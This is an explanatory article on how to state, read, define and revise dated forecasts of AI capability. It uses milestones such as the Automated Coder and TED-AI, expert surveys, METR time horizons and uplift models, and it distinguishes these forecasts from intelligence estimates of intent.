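# Dated forecasts of AI capability: how to state them, how to revise them, and how they differ from estimates of intent

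## What a dated capability forecast says, and what an intent estimate says

A dated capability forecast is a judgment of how likely artificial intelligence is to be technically able to do a defined thing by a given date. An intent estimate is a judgment of what an actor, such as a government, a company or an armed group, wants, plans or will decide to do. People preparing for advanced AI use both, often side by side and sometimes for the same year, and can easily mistake one for the other.

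"A leading AI lab will be able to automate its own research by the end of 2027" is a dated capability forecast. Its truth depends mostly on whether the lab's models can pick good experiments, run them and read the results as well as its human researchers do, how quickly the models are improving at this, and whether the lab has the computing power to run them in large numbers. An outside tester with access could check much of this without asking anyone what the lab plans. "The lab will choose to do so" is an estimate of intent, and it depends on people's decisions, which benchmark scores don't directly measure. The executives might want to beat a rival, or they might distrust whatever the automated researchers would build, and a board or a government might stop them.

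A capability forecast and an intent estimate don't imply each other. A lab might have a system that could do all its research but leave it idle while engineers worked on security. Another might decide to automate everything by a fixed date, spend accordingly, and fail because the models were not good enough. The American military has long distinguished the two, defining a capability as the ability to carry out a specified course of action, whether or not anyone intends to do so.

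Capability forecasts and intent estimates also relate to time differently. Once someone has built a system with a given capability, that remains true, so the probability that it has happened by a given date can only rise as the date moves later. A capability forecast therefore fits naturally onto a rising curve. An intent estimate describes a moment or a period, because intentions can change. A lab can decide in March to automate its research and drop the plan in June.

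### Reading a distribution over dates

Forecasters call the expected wait for an AI milestone a "timeline". A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over all the dates when the milestone could arrive, including very distant ones. The cumulative form is the easiest to read because each figure gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by a given date.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, works through a real example. It comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about a lab whose AI begins to improve itself. The milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Kokotajlo's forecast stood in early 2026, it came to this:

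| Date | Chance that TED-AI exists by then |
|---|---|
| during 2027 | 10% |
| January 2029 | 28% |
| during 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| some time after 2050 | 90% |

The January rows are dated to the ends of US presidential terms. Ord gives a separate probability for each term (28% for the current one, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after that), and the rows show the cumulative totals.

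The median arrival date is the point where the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which here is 2030. Kokotajlo thought TED-AI was as likely to arrive before that point as after it. He could hold that median and still think TED-AI fairly unlikely to arrive in 2030 itself.

An 80% range runs from the date at which the curve crosses 10% to the date at which it crosses 90%. Kokotajlo's range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. A tenth of the probability lies before the range and another tenth beyond it, so the forecaster gives a one in five chance to an outcome outside it.

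The modal year is the most likely year of arrival, when the cumulative curve climbs fastest. Ord puts Kokotajlo's at 2028. The table is too coarse to identify the year, but it shows the curve's shape. The cumulative probability rises by almost nine percentage points a year between January 2029 and January 2033, by about three a year over the next four years, and more slowly after that. The peak comes just before the first of those periods. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the time of the peak, so he thought TED-AI would probably not exist by the year he considered most likely for its arrival. These beliefs are consistent because arrival cannot come earlier than today but could come many decades late, and that long late tail makes the median later than the mode.

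Planners could also draw different conclusions from the same probability curve depending on whether they divide it into years or presidential terms. The most likely year is 2028, which falls in the term that ends in January 2029, but the next term is more likely than that one, by 35% to 28%.

So a date is close to useless without a label saying whether it is a mode or a median, and omitting the label is a common mistake. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, corrected several newspapers in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The newspapers had compared the group's old modal year with new figures that were medians, or that came from a model run on median settings, and had reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median did move later after the scenario came out, from 2028 in April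 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but counting from 2027, the old modal year, overstates that move by about a year.

Ord wants forecasters to stop compressing such curves into one number. Ord argues that almost everyone who is told "four years" hears "between three and five", and that many treat the named year as the moment when they may start complaining. Ord imagines a clever policymaker who hears the whole distribution and replies that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, but grants that it undersells the information in the curve. It undersells it by a lot, because someone with no idea could not say that there is a 63% chance of TED-AI by January 2033, and a government that believed the figure would have a lot to do. Still, the advice to publish the range along with the median is sound, and following it adds only one line.

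### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two forecasters can differ by decades because they are dating different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, divides these events into three stages. It applies the stages to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, but they work for narrower abilities too.

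The first stage is capability existence, when a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment follows when companies build the ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

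The time between stages is uncertain. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help speed its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues cite both precedents and warn against assuming that future gaps will match past ones.

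From here on, a dated capability forecast means a forecast of the first stage only, for two reasons. First, an AI that can find ways into secure networks or help design a pathogen may be dangerous while only its developer has it, so anyone responsible for security has to watch for its existence and cannot wait for it to spread. Second, deployment also depends on whether the company chooses to release the system, regulators allow it, and customers want it. A deployment forecast therefore combines a capability forecast with several intent estimates, and when it fails, it is hard to tell which part was wrong.

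Even the first stage depends partly on choice, since somebody has to keep paying for chips and training models. Forecasters commonly state an assumption about this. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier in November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) included the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecast therefore leaves out the probability of such a slowdown, which is a question about intent.

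Their main milestone brings the language of choice into a statement about ability in another way. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This imagined preference is a measure of how good the system is, not a prediction about hiring, and the milestone could arrive without any company dismissing a researcher.

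Readers can't always tell which stage a published number belongs to. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap in one place to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and in another to how the question was framed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the two as a question about tasks and a question about occupations, and merges the answers into a single estimate. That estimate mixes two stages if the gap reflects the need for deployment. If the gap is instead a framing effect, respondents gave very different dates for much the same thing, which is a reason to put less confidence in either date.

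*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), divides the sequence into more steps. It lists the different periods people have in mind when they talk about timelines: the time until a system with particular abilities exists, until AI affects the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI has taken over AI research and humans are no longer involved, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. Only the first is purely a matter of capability.

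### Who publishes forecasts, and who publishes estimates of intent

Timeline forecasts now come from four main kinds of source. Surveys collect the views of many AI researchers. The answers usually appear as cumulative curves like the one tabulated above, one for each respondent, with a combined curve drawn through them. Readers can confuse the width of each curve with the spread between curves. The width shows how unsure one expert is, and the spread shows how far the experts differ from one another. AI Impacts shades the middle half of the individual curves to make the spread visible. The weakness of surveys is their age. The 2047 figure rests on answers from 2023, and much has happened since.

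Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from anyone who takes part and update continuously. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026. However, the platform needs a question that can eventually be resolved, and its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI do.

A third group builds explicit models that project a date from trends in computing power or in measured AI performance. The AI Futures Project is currently the most prominent. In the November update, all the forecasters expected SAR to arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, far above the early-2026 figures in the table. Mowshowitz looked at the same evidence and put the chance of SAR arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

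Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and that it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. A date given by the leader of an AI company is partly a forecast and partly a plan, because a leader like Amodei knows more than most outsiders about what the models can do and also helps decide how much money goes into them.

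Intent estimates mostly come from different publishers than dated capability forecasts do. The main ones are intelligence services, which usually assess both capability and intent. The US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, *JP 1-02* (2009), defines an intelligence estimate as an appraisal meant to identify what an adversary could do in a given situation and rank those options by how likely the adversary is to take them. Identifying the options concerns capability, and ranking them concerns intent. The definition does not require a percentage or a date.

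In its yearly threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that the jihadist groups al-Qa'ida and ISIS still intend to attack the United States, but that setbacks had reduced their ability to mount large, complex attacks. On Taiwan, the agencies judged that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027", according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over the island by 2027. Both can be true, because the agencies' judgment is about intent and the Pentagon's statement is about capability. The word "currently" matters because plans can change faster than fleets. Many people had read 2027 as the date of a planned invasion, which the new assessment contradicts, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence*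 (2026) noted.

Capability can be evidence about intent, because someone who doubts that an action will work has a reason not to plan it. This is partly why the two are hard to separate. The same assessment, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, says Chinese officials recognise that a landing on Taiwan would be extremely difficult and might well fail.

Intelligence services have begun to make dated judgments of this kind about AI. According to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, the US agencies' 2025 assessment described China as seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. That year is a target date and doesn't indicate how likely China is to succeed, so copying it into a table of capability forecasts would repeat the Taiwan mistake.

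Policy analysts also work on both capability forecasts and intent estimates, and some criticise the official estimates. Writers in The National Interest (2026) complained that the 2026 assessment hedged on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) treats the two subjects separately. It first uses surveys, platforms and models to estimate when AGI might arrive, and gives a plausible window of 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier. A later chapter uses separate evidence to examine how the major powers are reacting to the prospect.

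A complete capability forecast includes a definition of the milestone, the conditions attached to it, a range of dates with probabilities, and an assessment of how sound the basis is. It also includes the disagreements, a record of each revision with its reasons, and an explanation of how others can grade the result.

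## Defining the milestone and the conditions attached to it

Before anyone can grade a dated forecast, the milestone needs an observable test, a judge, a deadline and a rule for borderline cases, which is easy to overlook. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, or by about 2050. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026).

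AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem if joint work with humans counts, but perhaps not if the AI must have worked alone. The distinction hardly matters for a forecast that gave 2050 as the date, which looks far too late either way, but it would decide a bet that closed in December 2026.

Whoever judges whether a milestone has been met must be able to observe what the test measures. Staff at an AI company can see how much of the research their models do, while outsiders depend on what the company releases or publishes. A forecast about AI capabilities inside a lab therefore needs either a judge with access or an agreed list of the public evidence that will count.

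### Three milestones and who could check them

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI, which people define in different ways, and forecasts narrower milestones instead. These include SAR, TED-AI and the Automated Coder (AC). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe an AC as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more detailed test for each milestone. The test for SAR relies on "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

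| Milestone | Detailed test | Limit on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Working alone, the AI gets as much coding done as the company's human coders would without any AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| SAR | The AI passes the AC test, and its research taste is as good as that of a human staff who all match the company's best researcher | 1% of the company's supply, on top of the AC's 5% for coding |
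| TED-AI | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | Any 10% of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power |

Without the limits on computing power, a company could pass the AC or SAR test by giving the AI all its chips, leaving none for the experiments the AI was supposed to speed up. All three tests also use a hypothetical in which the AI is dropped into the present day, so the standard of comparison stays fixed even as people's jobs change around the AI.

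An outsider could not observe an AC directly. The test compares a company that has AI and no human coders with the same company if it had human coders and no AI, and no real company operates either way. The nearest thing to a measurement is employees' opinions. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. A company with an AC would give up every software engineer to keep it. But the 40% doesn't mean that OpenAI was 40% of the way there, because the question covered whole teams and only three months, and a team can put off a lot of work for that long. Outsiders know the figure only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

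Outsiders can test whether a model meets part of the definition of an SAR. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), the group P-Zero Research compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight tasks drawn from real AI development. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The benchmark covers designing experiments and reading the results, but not choosing the problem, which is also part of the SAR test.

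Even a judge with access may not be able to publish what it saw. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". If it takes a specialist to tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold, an outsider is unlikely to be able to date an SAR to the month.

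TED-AI would be the easiest of the three to recognise from outside if the developer released it. Economists could draw a sample of remote jobs and test how many the system could do, but this would be expensive and would require access to the system.

The TED-AI test also falls short of the definition. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worries in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the test is weaker than its creators intended. A system could automate a job by doing it as well as the people who do it now, who are mostly not top experts, and the hardest research could fall within the 5% of jobs that the test exempts. Greenblatt also requires that an employer would prefer the AI to the top human expert in any reasonably important field of research, leaving aside physical work. So his dates for TED-AI refer to a somewhat harder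 milestone than the AI Futures Project's detailed test, although both use the same name.

The name SAR has also covered two milestones. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario, an SAR had to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The detailed definition required the equivalent of 30 times as many of the company's best researchers, each working 30 times faster. In December 2025 the group dropped the multipliers, so an SAR now only has to match those researchers. An SAR date from the original scenario therefore refers to a much harder milestone than one from a November 2026 forecast, and the two dates will differ even if the forecasters' view of AI progress has not changed.

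### How far the definition moves the date

The 69-year gap between machines outperforming humans at every task and the full automation of labour comes from a survey by Grace and colleagues. They recruited 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Each respondent who forecast a milestone gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth cumulative curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The survey's headline dates are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from a typical respondent's answer.

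"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" asked about human-level AI in two ways. One version, answered by 1,714 people, concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, answered by 774 people, concerned "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

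| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Researchers expect machines to be able to do every occupation decades later than every task. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, since an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first survey of the series, in 2016, researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

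Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. The HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. People who answered about occupations had first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. They may also have pictured more physical work. Or they may have forecast adoption, although the question told them not to. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment, but this can explain the difference only if respondents ignored that instruction.

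Whichever explanation is right, the wording has a very large effect. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date five times as far in the other direction.

Surveys also define HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used the term to mean machines that can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. An older definition requires only that machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Both standards are much lower than "every task". Sarma and colleagues at one point quote the older definition as if the 2047 figure were based on it, which would lead a reader relying on that passage to think AI researchers were far more cautious than they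 were.

In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. That survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, and a reader who goes by that date could think the answers are two years more recent than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published its first results in November 2025. The Institute asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. A year later Claude and Alpoge had their proof. Respondents to the 2023 survey, which produced the 2047 figure, had expected such a feat around 2050.

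### Turning a vague prediction into a testable one

In advice to the White House on AI policy, published in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant roughly what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described in an essay: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two people could watch the same system and disagree about whether it met this description. Greenblatt tried to resolve this ambiguity in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research in autumn 2025.

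He began by asking what such a system would be able to automate, and inferred three abilities:

- It could do all or virtually all of AI research and development, with progress at least about as fast as human researchers would achieve.
- In most scientific fields, it could take over virtually all the research work that people do remotely at any given company or lab.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of that work in America at once.

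He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, allowed that a generous reader might stretch it to the first half, and proposed to count the prediction as false if AI obviously could do none of the three by the start of July 2027. He thought employees of AI companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether AI had taken over AI research. The other two would take longer to settle, because an AI needs time to learn the background to each job, and the public might have to wait longer still if the developer held the system back.

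Anthropic had not given a probability, so Greenblatt had to supply one too. The company wrote "we expect" in its blog post, which suggests more than 50%. In its formal submission, it said only that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, which is compatible with a much lower figure. He settled on about 50%. The figure affects how harshly to judge a miss, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance will fail to happen about half the time.

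Greenblatt's version is much better than the original, but it doesn't cover partial success. The prediction fails if AI can do none of the three things, and presumably succeeds if it can do all of them. If AI could run AI research in June 2027 but still did most office jobs badly, his deadline rule wouldn't determine whether the prediction had come true. He identifies AI research as the minimum that Anthropic must have meant, and making that the deciding test would resolve such cases.

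Making a milestone testable can also narrow it. Amodei's description included writing extremely good novels, for which Greenblatt sets no test. Narrower targets are easier to reach, which is why Sarma and colleagues suspect that forecasting platforms give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. A forecast of the testable version should therefore keep its own name, so that readers don't mistake it for a forecast of the broader idea.

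Using his own version of the milestone, Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. In a later Redwood Research post, which reflects his views in February and March 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. This suggests that the 6% would have risen too, but the new figure does not replace it because it is for a different milestone with a later deadline.

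In the later post, too, a small change in the definition shifts the probability. Greenblatt gave 30% to "parity", the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave about 26% to full automation, where firing them all would slow the work by only about 5%.

Progress in the rest of 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate. But there was evidence that the first of his three tests was still some way from being met. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The 6% is therefore best quoted as Greenblatt's view in autumn 2025.

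Without a fixed definition, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic has changed its mind. NDTV reports that in October 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without depending on human researchers, was now more likely to become possible in 2027. He had previously thought 2028 more likely. If powerful AI includes the ability to automate AI research, as Greenblatt assumes, Clark's old date was later than Anthropic's official date for powerful AI, and his new one may be too.

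### What the forecast assumes

A conditional forecast applies only if its stated assumptions hold. *AI 2027* stated its assumptions plainly at first. Its *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) dated the arrival of superhuman coders assuming no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by AI companies themselves, and no significant supply chain disruption.

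The group later applied this assumption inconsistently. When it replaced its model in December 2025, the supporting documents implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, which would make them forecasts of what will actually happen. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not thought much about this in practice, and that some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. Their charts had therefore shown forecasts of different things side by side. They corrected the documents and decided that all their dates would from then on be conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's August median of November 2027 for an AC has this condition. Earlier dates from the group may not, so part of any difference between those dates and later ones could come from the new condition.

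The group chose such a forecast because it considered it more informative than one that tries to guess how likely various degrees of slowdown are. Governments have good reason to prefer it too. Suppose officials are deciding whether to slow AI development, and a forecaster gives them a late date because the forecaster expects them to slow it. The officials might conclude that they have plenty of time and do nothing, which would make the date wrong. A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes avoids this problem. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason. They argue that officials make little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show how their own choices would change it. The condition also keeps forecasters to the technical questions they know most about.

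Conditional dates are harder to use in practice. A hospital planning its defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks wants to know when the attacks will actually become possible, so it has to combine the conditional date with somebody else's estimate of the chance of a slowdown. Many readers will not realise that they need to do this, because news stories tend to leave out the conditions, just as they leave out whether a date is a mode or a median.

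The more serious difficulty is grading the forecast, because development never goes quite as fast as is technically feasible. Companies rent out chips they could have used for research, hold models back for safety testing, and lose months to disputes and reorganisations. The condition is therefore never literally met, and a forecaster who misses can always say that development did not go at full speed.

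The choice was still right for this group, whose main audience is people deciding whether to slow AI down, but the wording was too loose. The condition in the November update, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", is better. A company that sells computing time to customers is not deliberately slowing anything, so a missed date would count against the forecasters unless someone had slowed AI development on purpose. Greenblatt's forecasts include ordinary regulatory obstacles but mostly leave out aggressive government action against AI development, which he says may be a mistake. His dates therefore rest on slightly different assumptions from the AI Futures Project's, even where the milestone is the same.

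A condition, like a milestone, needs a test, a judge and a rule for borderline cases. The word "substantial" has none of these yet. A forecaster could supply them by stating, for example, that the forecast lapses if a law, an agreement or a company's announced decision stops the leading lab from training new models for three months or more, and otherwise stands.

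## From a measured trend to a published range of dates

Once forecasters have settled on a milestone and its conditions, most work out a date by starting with something measurable that rises as AI improves, such as how much faster engineers work with AI tools. They estimate its present level, its growth rate, and the level it will have reached when the milestone arrives, then extend the trend to that level to get a single date. To get a range, they replace each estimate with a spread of plausible values. They then draw a value at random from each spread, calculate the date, and repeat these two steps thousands of times.

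The arithmetic is usually simple. Most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs, and a small model makes it easy to see how much each one affects the forecast.

### The uplift model of August 2026

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues proposed a way to date the Automated Coder (AC) using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. They therefore tracked uplift minus 1, which is the part that AI adds, and assumed that it doubles at a steady rate. The model needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

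- a present uplift of 2x
- a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1
- an uplift of 20x when the AC arrives

Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that takes about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that puts the AC in May 2028.

For any other inputs, the formula is:

wait = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

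Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 32x at AC | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a 30% error in the doubling time changes the wait by 30%. The other two inputs matter less because they appear inside a logarithm. Halving the current value of uplift minus 1 adds only one doubling, or 5 months.

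Even so, the present uplift adds a lot of uncertainty to the forecast, because estimates of it differ so widely. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but thought its figures were too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean of the answers was 4x. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour that goes into AI research, and Kokotajlo presumed that the figure for coding alone would be higher. His 2x is a compromise between these estimates. At 1.04x, which he regarded as roughly a lower bound, the AC would not arrive until spring 2030.

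The doubling time comes mainly from the Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. However, the later survey came after Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of the company's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating the model as if it had come out when the trend predicted, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had a sense that growth was slower.

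Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they reported three times the true value of uplift minus 1 in both surveys, the estimate of the present level would be too high, but the doubling time would still be right because the exaggeration cancels out. The doubling time would be too short only if they exaggerated by a larger factor in the later survey.

By October the answers were even more extreme. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. In the three-parameter model, a 12x uplift is less than one doubling away from an AC, so it would arrive within about four months. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company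 by the same amount. A forecaster who uses staff surveys to measure growth should therefore use another source for the present level.

The threshold of 20x also involves some judgment. The AI Futures Project's full model gives 32x in the median case. Lifland and colleagues lowered it to 20x because the model leaves out companies' ability to use AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

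The assumption of steady doubling is harder to defend. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work, which helps explain why Kokotajlo's published median for the AC, November 2027, was half a year earlier than the simple model's date. But it is easy to count AI's help twice, because AI is already speeding up progress today. An earlier version of the full model treated the current rate of progress as what humans would have achieved unaided. The group corrected this mistake in August, since it would have made the AC look closer than it was.

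### Time horizon and revenue as alternatives

The AI Futures Project originally forecast the date of the AC by extrapolating time horizons. METR measures these by paying skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recording how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the number describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

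*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of November 20, 2026, gives the current figures. It puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour.

One big advantage of time horizon over uplift is that METR can test public models itself, without relying on what a company's employees believe. METR also has results for models going back to 2019, so forecasters can check whether a trend has held.

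Measurements become unreliable when models get close to the limit of the tasks. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019, slightly less than two doublings a year, implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that her median forecast was 24 hours, because growth might have sped up, and that her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. This is a good way to turn a trend into a range. A few weeks later METR estimated that the new Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from the lower figure to the higher one would take about 13 months at the current doubling time. By November the best result was 27 hours, close to Cotra's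 original median, although METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is loose.

METR has since added longer tasks, which should help with the noise but not with the threshold. Nobody knows what time horizon a model needs to count as an AC, because the definition doesn't settle it and no experiment has. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score the result. The people who set the human times had no previous knowledge of the project, much like a new hire or a freelancer. Engineers at an AI company work on a large body of code that they already know, discuss it with colleagues, and often have to decide what the goal should be. An AI might need a horizon of several years on METR's tasks before it could replace these engineers, or a few weeks might be enough if a company can divide most projects into short pieces.

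This threshold is loose. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If the 50% horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches one working month in September 2027, one year in about October 2028 and three years in March 2029, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. A forecaster could defend any of these thresholds, and the dates span a year and a half. By comparison, raising the uplift threshold from 20x to 32x moved the date by less than four months.

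It is also possible that no finite horizon is enough. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon never becomes infinite. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the one-year horizon comes about five months sooner, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, in November 2029, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. Forecasters call such a trend superexponential, and they disagree strongly about how far time horizons will follow one. METR found that for models released up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date, but this doesn't rule out a later change in the trend.

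Some critics think time horizons are a poor basis for any forecast. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The tasks involve no other agents, rarely penalize mistakes and seldom require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's results with data from inside AI companies and finds that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work.

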